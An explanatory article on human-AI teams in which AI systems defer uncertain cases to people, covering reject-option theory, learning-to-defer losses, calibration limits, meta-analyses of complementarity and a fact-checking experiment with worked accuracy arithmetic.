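# Human-AI team accuracy when AI systems defer to people on uncertain cases

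## What does it mean for an AI system to defer to a person?

Deferral is a way of dividing work between an AI system and a person. The AI decides the cases it is likely to get right and leaves the rest to a human reviewer. Online platforms use deferral to moderate content and payment companies use it to detect fraud, mostly because they have too many cases for people to review and an AI working alone would make too many mistakes. Research on deferral comes partly from machine learning, where it dates back to work on pattern recognition around 1970, and partly from experiments on how people make decisions with a computer's help. Researchers in both fields study whether the AI and the person together are right more often than either would be alone.

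An AI filter for wildlife photographs is a simple example. Camera traps in the Serengeti take a picture when something moves nearby, but about seven in ten pictures are empty because wind or heat set off the camera. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied an AI filter that removes the empty pictures before anyone labels the species. The AI gives each picture a score between 0 (surely empty) and 1 (surely an animal). When the score falls between two cut-offs, the AI makes no decision and a person looks at the picture. The researchers chose the cut-offs by testing many pairs on pictures that volunteers had already labelled, and kept a pair that gave high overall accuracy while sending few pictures to people.

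The team chose to send about 1% of the pictures to people. A memory card holds some 5,000 pictures, so a volunteer sees about 50 of them. Bondi and colleagues put the human work at three hours a month at most, against 302 hours for checking everything. The 302 hours is based on ten seconds for each of 109,000 pictures, although the researchers estimate one second for an easy one. At one second for each easy picture, a full check would take about 33 hours, so the AI would still reduce the work about tenfold. The AI was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and only 57.7% of those it passed on, so the band did pick out pictures that are hard for the AI. Even a flawless reviewer of that 1% would have raised overall accuracy by only about 0.4 of a percentage point.

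### Confidence, calibration and complementarity

A deferred case is one the AI leaves to a person, and an answered case is one the AI answers itself. The deferral rate is the share of all cases that the AI defers (1% in the Serengeti), and coverage is the share it answers. Abstention is a broader term for any case where the AI gives no answer, even if no person is available to take over. A chatbot that says it does not know is also abstaining.

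An AI system usually defers when its confidence is low. Confidence is a numerical estimate of the chance that the AI's answer is right. According to *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a common measure for a system that sorts things into classes is the highest probability it gives to any class. For example, if the system gives a picture a 10% chance of containing an animal, it answers "empty" with 90% confidence. The confidence threshold is the level at or below which the AI defers.

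*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons an AI may be at risk of error. A case may be ambiguous, like a brown shape in brown grass, and more training pictures may not help if the information is missing from the image. Or the case may be unlike anything in the training data, such as a picture from a camera with a broken sensor. A confidence threshold can miss the second kind of case, because a system can be wrong about unfamiliar input and still have a high confidence score.

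A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, define calibration relative to a way of grouping cases: within each group, the stated probability has to match the average frequency of the outcome. Calibration in this sense can be very easy to achieve. If about 70% of the pictures in a camera-trap collection are empty, a filter that gave every picture a 70% chance of being empty would be calibrated over the whole collection. It would still be useless for deferral, because its scores wouldn't separate the pictures it gets right from those it gets wrong. A deferral rule needs confidence that tends to be higher on the cases the system gets right.

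Team accuracy is the share of all cases, answered and deferred, that end with the right decision. A team achieves complementarity when its accuracy is higher than that of the AI alone and of the person alone. This can happen because people and machines make different mistakes, but it isn't guaranteed. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested it on 952 questions about general knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, got 68.9% of them right, and the human participants' majority answer was right on 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more questions than the AI alone. The gain could have been larger, because the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of all the questions. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers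 as in its right ones, so confidence could not be used to identify the questions where people would have helped.

### Who has the last word

In the delegation setting, the AI's answer is final on the cases it answers, and the person sees only the deferred ones. The Serengeti filter works this way, and so does much content moderation. In Nalisnick and colleagues' description, a model handles plainly prohibited material, and a human moderator, who can draw on cultural context, judges the ambiguous posts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fraud detection, where analysts see perhaps 5% of purchases and the model handles the rest.

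In the advice setting, the person makes every decision and sees the AI's answer unless the AI defers. For example, a radiologist might read every scan, with the AI's opinion when it gives one and unaided when it defers. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, distinguish this setting from delegation by what the system allocates. Under delegation, the system allocates authority and bypasses the person on the cases it answers, whereas in the advice setting it allocates only information and the person always keeps the authority.

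In practice, a person may still see the AI's tentative view of a case it defers. Leitão and colleagues note that fraud analysts typically see the model's score on the purchases that reach them.

The distinction between delegation and advice matters most for questions of trust. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means not following it when it is right. On cases the AI answers, either can lower accuracy only if a person can overrule the answer, and under delegation nobody can. If the filter discards a picture of a distant zebra, the volunteer's trust in the filter makes no difference, because the volunteer never sees the picture. (The project's managers can still trust the filter too much when they set the cut-offs, but that is a mistake about the deferral rate.) In the advice setting, the volunteer would have seen the same picture with the suggestion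 "empty", and might have caught the error or accepted it.

Seeing an AI's output can make people more or less accurate. In one dataset that Giacchetta and colleagues analysed, people identifying objects in noisy images were right about 77% of the time unaided and about 85% when they saw a short list of likely labels, though the two figures come from separate experiments. In another, people sorting emails into legitimate and fraudulent were right about 79% of the time unaided and about 76% when they saw a model's answer, a small difference on a test set of about 200 messages. Neither change could have occurred under delegation, where accuracy on the cases the AI answers is the AI's own.

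### The arithmetic of team accuracy

For the delegation setting, team accuracy is a matter of bookkeeping. With d for the deferral rate:

**team accuracy = (1 − d) × AI accuracy on answered cases + d × human accuracy on deferred cases**

Either the AI or the person decides each case, so the formula holds for any AI and any person. Each accuracy in the formula applies to only a subset of the cases. The second is the person's accuracy on the uncertain cases that the AI defers, which may be well below that person's accuracy in general.

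Suppose a filter sorts 1,000 pictures and gets 880 right. It gets 120 right among the 200 pictures it is least confident about, 180 among the next 200, 192 among the next 200, and 388 among the last 400. A volunteer is right 80% of the time on each of these groups. If the filter defers the 200 least certain pictures to the volunteer, it gets 760 of the other 800 right (95%), and the volunteer gets 160 of the 200 right. Team accuracy is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, compared with 88% for the filter alone and 80% for the volunteer alone. The table shows team accuracy at other deferral rates.

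| Deferral rate | AI accuracy on answered cases | Human accuracy on deferred cases | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0% | – | 88.0% |
| 20% | 95.0% | 80% | 92.0% |
| 40% | 96.7% | 80% | 90.0% |
| 60% | 97.0% | 80% | 86.8% |
| 100% | – | 80% | 80.0% |

As the filter defers more, its accuracy on the cases it still answers rises, because it passes its less certain cases to the volunteer and any errors on them are counted as the volunteer's. The team's accuracy peaks when the filter defers 20% of cases. It then declines because the second batch of 200 pictures, which the filter would have got 90% right, goes to a volunteer who gets 80% right. At 60%, the team does worse than the filter would have done alone.

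This is a practical worry because the usual way to score an abstaining system counts only the cases it answers. Hendrickx and colleagues list better performance on those cases as the first benefit of letting a model abstain. Ruggieri and Pugnana give two standard forms of the problem. One fixes an acceptable error rate on answered cases and maximizes how many are answered. The other fixes the coverage, or share of cases answered, and minimizes errors on those cases. Both are sensible goals for the model, but neither measures how well the person handles the remaining cases, so a system could do well on either measure and still fall in the 60% row of the table.

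In the advice setting, the person also decides the cases the AI answers, so the first term uses human accuracy on those cases with the AI's answer in view, instead of AI accuracy. In the 20% row, suppose the volunteer also reviews the 800 answered pictures. A volunteer who accepts every answer gets 760 right, the same as under delegation despite the extra work. Total over-reliance therefore doesn't make the team less accurate than delegation, but it leaves in place 40 errors that a more alert volunteer might have corrected. Yet when the AI is usually right, a volunteer who challenges its answers can also lower accuracy. Correcting 12 of the 40 errors but wrongly overturning 15 of the 760 correct answers leaves 757 right, three fewer than under delegation.

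### From a priced rejection to a second decision-maker

The idea of a machine that may decline to answer is older than most of machine learning. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input, and showed how its error rate trades off against its rejection rate.

In Ruggieri and Pugnana's version of the rule, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer 0, and a rejection some fixed amount a. If the system's confidence c is its true chance of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − c, so the system should reject whenever c is below 1 − a. If the penalty for rejection is 0.1, for example, the system rejects every case where its confidence is below 90%. With only two possible answers, confidence in the likelier one is always at least 50%, so the system has no reason to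 reject anything when the penalty for rejection is 0.5 or more.

The penalty for deferring is the same for every case, and it has to account for everything that happens afterwards, including the delay, the clerk's wages and the clerk's mistakes. Leitão and colleagues trace the next step to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who in 2016 built the reject option into the training of the classifier, still with a constant penalty.

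*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the constant loss for each case passed on with the loss of an actual decision-maker. In this scheme, called learning to defer, the model either makes a prediction, which stands, or outputs PASS, and an outside decision-maker settles the case, possibly with information that the model lacks. The training objective counts the model's loss for each case it answers and the decision-maker's loss for each case it passes on. If that loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the average over all cases is the team's error rate, which is the accounting identity written in terms of errors instead of accuracy. Madras and colleagues also proved that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer, in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case.

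Their example is a model that looks for melanoma and does badly on the kind without pigment. With a fixed penalty for deferring, it should pass such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting unpigmented melanoma, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The model should also pass the doctor cases about which it is fairly confident if the doctor knows that illness especially well. A low confidence score alone can't determine who should decide, which is the argument for training deferral rules on data about both the model and the doctor.

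*Predict Responsibly* used a second neural network, given an extra piece of information, in place of human decision-makers. In one test on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, flipping 30% of this network's answers for defendants below the average age made it less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring models still beat both, because they learned to defer more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger ones'. This shows that the method can find and exploit a stable pattern of strengths. Human reviewers may not have such a stable pattern, since they can get tired or change their judgment when they learn that a machine deferred the case.

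Bondi and colleagues similarly criticize most of the later work for assuming that people judge a case the same way whether or not they are part of a team with an AI. The identity does not show how accurate people are on deferred cases, and an estimate from their ordinary work may be wrong. It also does not show what people do with answered cases when they can overrule the AI. The deferral rate still has to be chosen too, and changing it changes which cases are deferred, so accuracy can change on both the deferred and the answered cases.

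## When does handing a case to a person make the team more accurate?

Deferring a case raises the team's expected accuracy if the person is more likely than the AI to get that case right. Nalisnick and colleagues derive this rule from expected error. Count a wrong decision as 1 and a right one as 0, and let x stand for everything the system can observe about a case. If the AI answers, the expected error is 1 minus the AI's chance of being right, given x. If the AI defers, it is 1 minus the person's chance of being right, given x. The team's error rate is the average over all cases, so it is lowest when each case goes to whoever has the smaller expected error:

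**defer if P(person is right | x) > P(AI is right | x)**

The rule compares the person and the AI on each case, so the person's overall accuracy doesn't determine who should decide. Even a mediocre reviewer should get the cases on which the AI is less accurate. If deferring has a downside, such as taking up the reviewer's time, the person's advantage has to be large enough to outweigh it.

### What the person knows and the model does not

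An ideal model, meaning one that assigns every answer its true probability given the input, gains from deferring only if the person has information the model lacks. Suppose a camera-trap picture is blurry, and 70% of the pictures that look exactly like it contain an animal. The ideal model answers "animal" and is right 70% of the time. A volunteer who sees only the same picture can't beat that on average, and will do worse by sometimes answering "empty".

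A volunteer who knows that a herd passed the camera that morning can do better. Medicine has many cases like this. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors assessing bleeding in the gut, who may consider whether the patient takes blood-thinning drugs. The standard risk score uses nine variables and leaves those drugs out, so an algorithm trained only on those nine can't take them into account.

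Real models aren't ideal, so a person with the same information can also be more accurate. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes both kinds of advantage. The expert may recognize a pattern that is too complicated for the model to learn from the available data, or may have side information, in which case more data wouldn't help the model. The first advantage can shrink as models improve, but the second lasts until somebody gives the system the missing information.

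### Why low AI confidence is not enough

Suppose a task has two equally large groups of cases. The AI is right on 60% of the first group and 80% of the second, and its confidence matches those figures. The person is right on 55% of the first group and 95% of the second. The AI alone is right on 70% of all cases, and the person alone is right on 75%.

A confidence threshold defers the first group, where the AI is less sure. The person is right on 55% of that group and the AI is right on 80% of the second, so team accuracy averages 67.5%, which is worse than either alone. If the second group is deferred instead, the AI is right on 60% of the first group and the person is right on 95% of the second. Team accuracy then averages 77.5%, which is better than either alone. No confidence threshold can do this, because a threshold high enough to defer the second group also defers the first, which leaves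 the person to decide every case with 75% accuracy.

Deferring changes team accuracy by the share of cases deferred times the person's advantage over the AI on those cases. Here that is half of −5 points, or −2.5, in the first group and half of +15, or +7.5, in the second. The AI's low confidence is a good guide to which cases to defer when the person does about equally well on every kind of case, like the volunteer in the earlier example, but a poor one when the same cases are hard for both the person and the AI.

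### Training a system to defer

To apply the rule, a system needs to estimate both the AI's and the person's chance of being right on each new case. The simplest method is to train one model to answer and another to predict when the person will be right, then compare the two estimates. Mozannar and Sontag train a single network to do both. If a task has K possible answers, their network has K + 1 outputs, and the extra one means "defer". A standard function called softmax turns the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. For each training example, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is:

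**loss = −log(share on the correct answer) − R × log(share on "defer")**

R is 1 if the person got the example right and 0 otherwise. The first term gets smaller as the network puts a larger share on the correct answer, as in ordinary training. The second gets smaller as the network puts a larger share on "defer", but it drops out when the person was wrong. The two terms compete because the shares must add up to 1. In use, the system defers if the share on "defer" is at least as large as the share on any answer.

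The two groups above show how this reproduces the rule. Suppose that in the second group the answer is "animal" with probability 80% and "empty" with probability 20%, and the person is right 95% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these three numbers, which gives 41% for "animal", 10% for "empty" and 49% for "defer". The system defers because "defer" has the largest share. In the first group, the numbers are 60%, 40% and 55%, which give shares of 39%, 26% and 35%, so the system answers.

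This loss is a substitute for the team's error rate, which is too hard to minimize directly. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the substitute is consistent, meaning the decisions that minimize it also minimize the error rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any decision rule.

One reason to train the answering and deferring parts together is that a model may be too simple to fit every case. If it is trained alone, it will try to fit them all and may do badly throughout. When an expert is perfect on most cases, training that takes the expert into account can instead fit the model to the cases that the expert gets wrong. In one test on small photographs, with a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories, joint training on 2,000 examples gave a team accuracy of 70.1%, against 62.3% for the two-model method.

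Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this benefit. Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of the loss that gives less weight to learning the answers the expert already gets right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that any such reweighting makes the loss inconsistent. But on 200 simulated data sets with a very simple model, the version that ignored those answers entirely beat the two-model method by 6.4 percentage points on average, while the original, consistent loss only matched that method.

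A different guarantee, meant for limited models, is that minimizing the loss will find a model that makes the team perfect if one of the chosen type exists. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Mozannar and Sontag's loss and its early extensions lack this guarantee. Pugnana and colleagues used a later loss that has it. But the guarantee rarely applies in practice, because a perfect team is possible on few of the tasks that need a human reviewer.

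*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the reverse arrangement, in which a person decides when to hand a task to the machine. In its mathematical model, the machine that is most accurate alone can perform much worse in a team than one designed for the cases it will receive. For example, if travellers never let an AI agent book their business trips, its designer should optimize it for personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business travel. Finding the best design is computationally intractable in general, but the paper gives efficient methods for some cases.

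### Estimating whether the person will be right

A system can make good deferral decisions and still give a misleading estimate of the person's accuracy. This matters if, for example, a hospital wants to know how risky its deferred cases are. With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the estimate is the share on "defer" divided by the share on everything else. In the second group above, that is 49% divided by 51%, or about 95%, which is correct. But the network can put more than half on "defer", and the estimated chance that the person is right then exceeds 100%.

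In an experiment with a simulated expert, Verma and Nalisnick found that the estimated chance of the expert being right exceeded 100% on 39.4% of test pictures. After the estimates were capped at 100%, they still differed from the expert's actual accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Their alternative, called one-vs-all, replaces the competing shares with a separate yes-or-no question for each answer and another for whether the person will be right. Its estimates can't exceed 100%, and the average gap fell to 3.0 points. Its training loss is also consistent, and in their experiments the teams were about as accurate as before or more accurate.

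### The data that training needs

Each training example has to contain the case, the correct answer and the person's decision. Ordinary data sets don't include the person's decision. To collect it, someone has to ask the future reviewers, or people like them, to judge many cases, including many of the kind that the AI will later handle itself. Mozannar and Sontag note that this can be prohibitively expensive for data sets with millions of examples.

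They tested a method that needs fewer human labels. They used human labels for only about 5,000 photographs to train a model that predicts when a typical labeller makes a mistake, then used its predictions to fill in R for 50,000 other photographs. (Only R has to be filled in, because the loss doesn't depend on which wrong answer the person gave.) The resulting team was right on 96.3% of test photographs, compared with 95.2% for the average labeller and 95.1% for the two-model method. The researchers took real people's answers from existing records, so none of the labellers knew that an AI had deferred to them.

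In many jobs, past records of human decisions show only what followed from the action somebody took, as Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*. A lender's files, for example, show the profit or loss at the interest rate the lender offered, but not what a different rate would have brought. If staff always treat a certain kind of case the same way, the files contain no differently treated cases to compare. Gao and colleagues suggest that in some settings such consistency can be a sign of expertise, which a system can learn from, but nobody can confirm this from the records alone.

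### The limits of routing

Routing gives each case to either the AI or a person, so a case that both would get wrong stays wrong. Team accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of cases that at least one of them gets right. In Xu and colleagues' test, this limit was 77.8%, about nine percentage points above the accuracy of the AI alone. The limit is lower when the AI and the person tend to fail on the same cases.

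To reach the ceiling on team accuracy, the router (the part of the system that assigns each case to the AI or the person) would have to identify the cases the person will get right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that its estimates must at least be detailed enough to separate the cases on which the person is better from the rest. This gets harder as the person's expertise becomes more specific. A router that predicted an expert's performance well enough might contain so much of the expert's knowledge that the team would no longer need the expert.

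Private information lets a person beat an ideal model, but it also makes it harder to know when to ask that person, because the router can't detect which cases the person has it for. Suppose that an AI is right on 80% of a group of scans that all look alike to it. The doctor knows the medical history of half the patients and is always right about them, but is right only 50% of the time about the others. The router can't distinguish the two halves, so it compares the doctor's average of 75% with the AI's 80% and never defers. If it could identify the patients whose history the doctor knew, it would defer those cases, and team accuracy would rise to 90%.

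Handing each case to either the AI or a person also loses accuracy when each has only part of the answer. In an example from Pugnana and colleagues, a patient belongs to one of four categories, which depend on two yes-or-no facts. The AI has one fact, perhaps from the vital signs, and the doctor learns the other by talking to the patient. Each can rule out two categories and has to guess between the remaining two, so each is right 50% of the time. Routing can't raise this above 50%, because the AI's fact doesn't help predict who will guess correctly. Even a router that always picked the correct guess when there was one would reach only 75%, since both guess wrong a quarter of the time. A system that combined the two facts would be right every time.

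Pugnana and colleagues propose asking the expert for information and giving it to a second model, which makes the final decision. They tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays, using simulated experts based on real doctors' assessments. When the expert supplied only a verdict of healthy or not, asking worked no better than deferring. When the second model received the share of doctors who had identified each of four conditions in the X-ray, it was up to about five percentage points more accurate than deferral. But those shares pooled the opinions of at least three doctors, so some of the gain may have come from consulting more people. The team was also more accurate than either the expert or the AI alone only when the system asked about at least 95% of the X-rays, which saves almost no human work.

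Combining two opinions can produce too much confidence if they rest on the same evidence. Suppose an AI and a volunteer each think there is an 80% chance that a picture shows a zebra. If their evidence is independent and zebras are otherwise as likely as not, the combined chance is about 94%. If both are looking at the same patch of stripes, the chance may still be 80%, and the higher figure counts the stripes twice. Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this double counting in a data set of nearly 29,000 human judgments of pictures. When they combined the judgments with an AI's predictions using a standard formula that assumes independence, the version of the AI with the best-calibrated confidence never gave the best combined result. In a separate test with a simulated human, the best-calibrated AI did give the best result when the human used only information that the AI didn't have.

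### What calibration cannot guarantee

A team can be less accurate than every one of its members even when they are all calibrated, meaning that each member's confidence is accurate. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider yes-or-no questions on which every member gives a calibrated probability, and a fixed rule, with no randomness, turns those probabilities into a decision using no other information. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate member, whatever the task, and they show that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same member. Any rule that really draws on more than one member will therefore be less accurate than all of them on some tasks.

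For example, an AI and a volunteer each estimate the chance that a picture contains an animal, and each always says either 90% or 40%. In each of two collections of 100 pictures, both say 90% on 45 pictures and both say 40% on another 45. They disagree on the remaining ten, where the AI says 90% on five and the volunteer says 90% on the other five. None of those ten pictures contains an animal in the first collection, but all ten do in the second. In each collection, the animals can be distributed among the other 90 pictures so that both the AI and the volunteer are perfectly calibrated. The table shows how many pictures each rule gets right.

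| Rule | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI, or always the volunteer | 75 | 75 |
| Follow whoever is more confident | 70 | 80 |
| Follow whoever is less confident | 80 | 70 |

Following the more confident member works in one collection and fails in the other, even though the stated probabilities are the same in both. When the AI states 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time on average, but its accuracy may be very different on the pictures where the volunteer disagrees. To choose a rule, the team needs to know who is usually right when the two disagree.

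The theorem makes an exception for certainty. It is always safe to follow a calibrated member that gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, but a probability of 95% isn't enough for this guarantee. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one side the main authority and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes. They mention automated line calls in tennis as a similar arrangement.

The theorem doesn't rule out complementarity or show how often mixed rules fail. It doesn't apply to learning to defer, which uses data on how the AI's predictions, the person's predictions and the correct answers are related. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either this kind of data or independence between the members' predictions, which nobody can generally ensure for a person and an AI.

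### How often human-AI teams beat their best member

Experiments also suggest that complementarity, where a team does better than either the person or the AI alone, is not the default. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

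Results varied widely around the average. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the team tended to beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team tended to do worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Teams lost accuracy on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27). The average for creative tasks was positive (g = 0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

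Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis discusses, illustrate the pattern. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

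This explanation applies only to the advice setting, which covers more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether such teams gain or lose. The meta-analysis is strong evidence that adding a person to an AI doesn't automatically help, but it provides little evidence about delegation.

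The result is also less settled than the overall average suggests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 original papers and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Average results were slightly positive with such feedback (g = 0.12) and negative without it (g = −0.17), although neither was clearly different from zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

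A later analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a similar overall pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers containing 1,955 results. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). On the 171 results that also included the AI alone, teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Teams that divided the work, for example by giving people and AI different sub-tasks, did better against this standard than teams that didn't. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of dividing the work. The newer comparison is exploratory and covers many ways of dividing the work besides deferring whole cases.

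## How much accuracy did deferral add when people checked facts with an AI?

Deferral raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points in a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of people was right on 80.6%. When the AI deferred its least certain sentences to people, the team was right on 89.3%. It was more accurate than either the AI or the people alone, which most human-AI teams are not. The researchers then tested whether some help from the AI would make people more accurate on the deferred sentences.

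### The sentences, the AI and the raters

The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw the whole answer and judged one sentence in it. In an illustrative example, the answer explains why some lakes are green, and the rater checks the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers rated every sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

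The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 language model, that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence for or against them, and picked short quotations from the pages it found. It then explained whether the quotations supported each claim and gave an overall verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

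The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence. They discarded outputs that broke the required format, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became its confidence. For example, if 24 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the AI's answer was "accurate" with 73% confidence. Confidence ranged from 50% to 100% and was fairly well calibrated, so the AI was more accurate when its confidence was higher.

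The people were paid participants from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research. They weren't professional fact-checkers. They took a short tutorial and a quiz, and could search the web as they worked. In the first wave of the experiment they were right 75.1% of the time individually. Combining about five or six ratings per sentence into a majority vote gave the 80.6%. (An appendix to the paper puts the majority vote at 84.7%, which is still below the AI.)

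### Where the 1.6 points came from

The AI deferred every sentence on which its confidence was 62% or lower, which came to 280 of the 1,918 (14.6%). The majority vote was right on 71.3% of these sentences, and the AI was right on 60.5%.

These figures also give the AI's accuracy on the sentences it answered. It was right on about 1,682 sentences overall and about 169 of the deferred ones, so it got about 1,513 of the other 1,638 right, or 92.4%. The accounting identity then reproduces the team's result:

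**team accuracy = 0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% = 89.3%**

People were less accurate on the deferred sentences than on sentences in general, so the sentences the AI deferred were harder for people too. Deferral still helped because the AI's accuracy fell much further, from 92.4% on the sentences it answered to 60.5% on the ones it deferred. People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the deferred sentences, which made up 14.6% of the total, so deferral raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 31 more correct verdicts. If people had made no mistakes on the 280 deferred sentences, the team would have reached 93.5%, because nobody checked the AI's own answers, which included about 125 errors.

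Each additional correct verdict would take about three and a half hours of rating at the speed of the later waves. The 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings, at 5.5 each, and raters in those waves completed about 14 an hour, for a total of 110 hours. Using one person per sentence would take less time but be less accurate. Unassisted individuals in the second wave were right on about 67% of the deferred sentences, which implies a team accuracy of about 88.7%, one percentage point above the AI alone.

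Having people rate everything would have taken about 10,500 ratings and been less accurate than using the AI alone. Deferral therefore used people where they had an advantage and saved most of the work. Whether the remaining ratings are worth collecting depends on how much a wrong verdict matters. The researchers were interested in cases where it may matter a lot, because companies use judgments like these to train and evaluate AI systems.

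### What to show people on a deferred sentence

An AI's output may still be useful when the AI isn't sure of its verdict. In the second wave, Jain and colleagues divided new Prolific raters into ten groups averaging about 72 people. One group worked unassisted, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output, with warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right on the 280 deferred sentences.

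| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All deferred sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row. The paper also gives the unassisted average as 69.3% in one place, but 67.3% fits the breakdown in the table.

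Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did about 15 points better than unassisted raters when the AI was right, and about 16 points worse when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on 40% of the sentences selected by the deferral rule, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the overall difference from unassisted raters was too small to distinguish from chance. The same help would have improved accuracy if the AI had nearly always been right, so help that works well across all sentences can be a poor choice for the deferred ones.

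The quoted evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the search results may be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who sees the quotations without the AI's verdict has to reach their own conclusion, which may be better than the AI's.

Other forms of help were less effective. Raters who saw only the search results, without the selected quotations, were right 68.7% of the time. Those who saw two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, had the lowest average accuracy, 64.9%. This format had twice as much text as the next longest, and raters may have stopped reading. Showing the AI's verdict and confidence without reasoning made raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers also offered an extra hour's pay to raters who got at least 80% right, but raters still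 followed the AI's mistakes.

The advantage of quoted evidence in this wave is promising, but the statistics are not strong. Of the nine forms of help, only quoted evidence showed a significant improvement over unassisted raters (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme would still be about one in five. Quoted evidence was significantly better than only two of the other eight forms.

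Some support comes from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), in which 208 online participants saw an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites and decided whether to use each verdict or call for more research. They most often named the underlying documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But everyone could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much they improved accuracy. The documents were also in the same window as the verdict. In an earlier study that the paper describes, the evidence was behind links, and participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time.

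### Showing possible answers instead of evidence

Another option is to show people several possible answers, so that they don't fix on one. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) had earlier combined this idea with deferral in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*. For each small photograph, their AI gave a list of labels designed to include the correct one about 90% of the time. Such lists can get long when the AI is uncertain, so the researchers trained a second system that deferred about a fifth of the pictures to people without a list, which let it give shorter lists for the rest. A person made the final decision on every picture.

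Participants were right 76% of the time with the deferring system and 67% of the time when they saw a list of labels for every picture. Each group had 30 people, who saw only 15 pictures, three of them deferred. The researchers deliberately chose three whose lists didn't contain the correct label, and participants who saw those lists picked one of the wrong labels 93% of the time. The experiment shows how much a bad list can mislead people, but because the pictures were chosen this way, the nine-point gain doesn't estimate what deferral would add in ordinary use. In a separate experiment without deferral, people were right 76% of the time whether they saw a list or only the AI's first choice.

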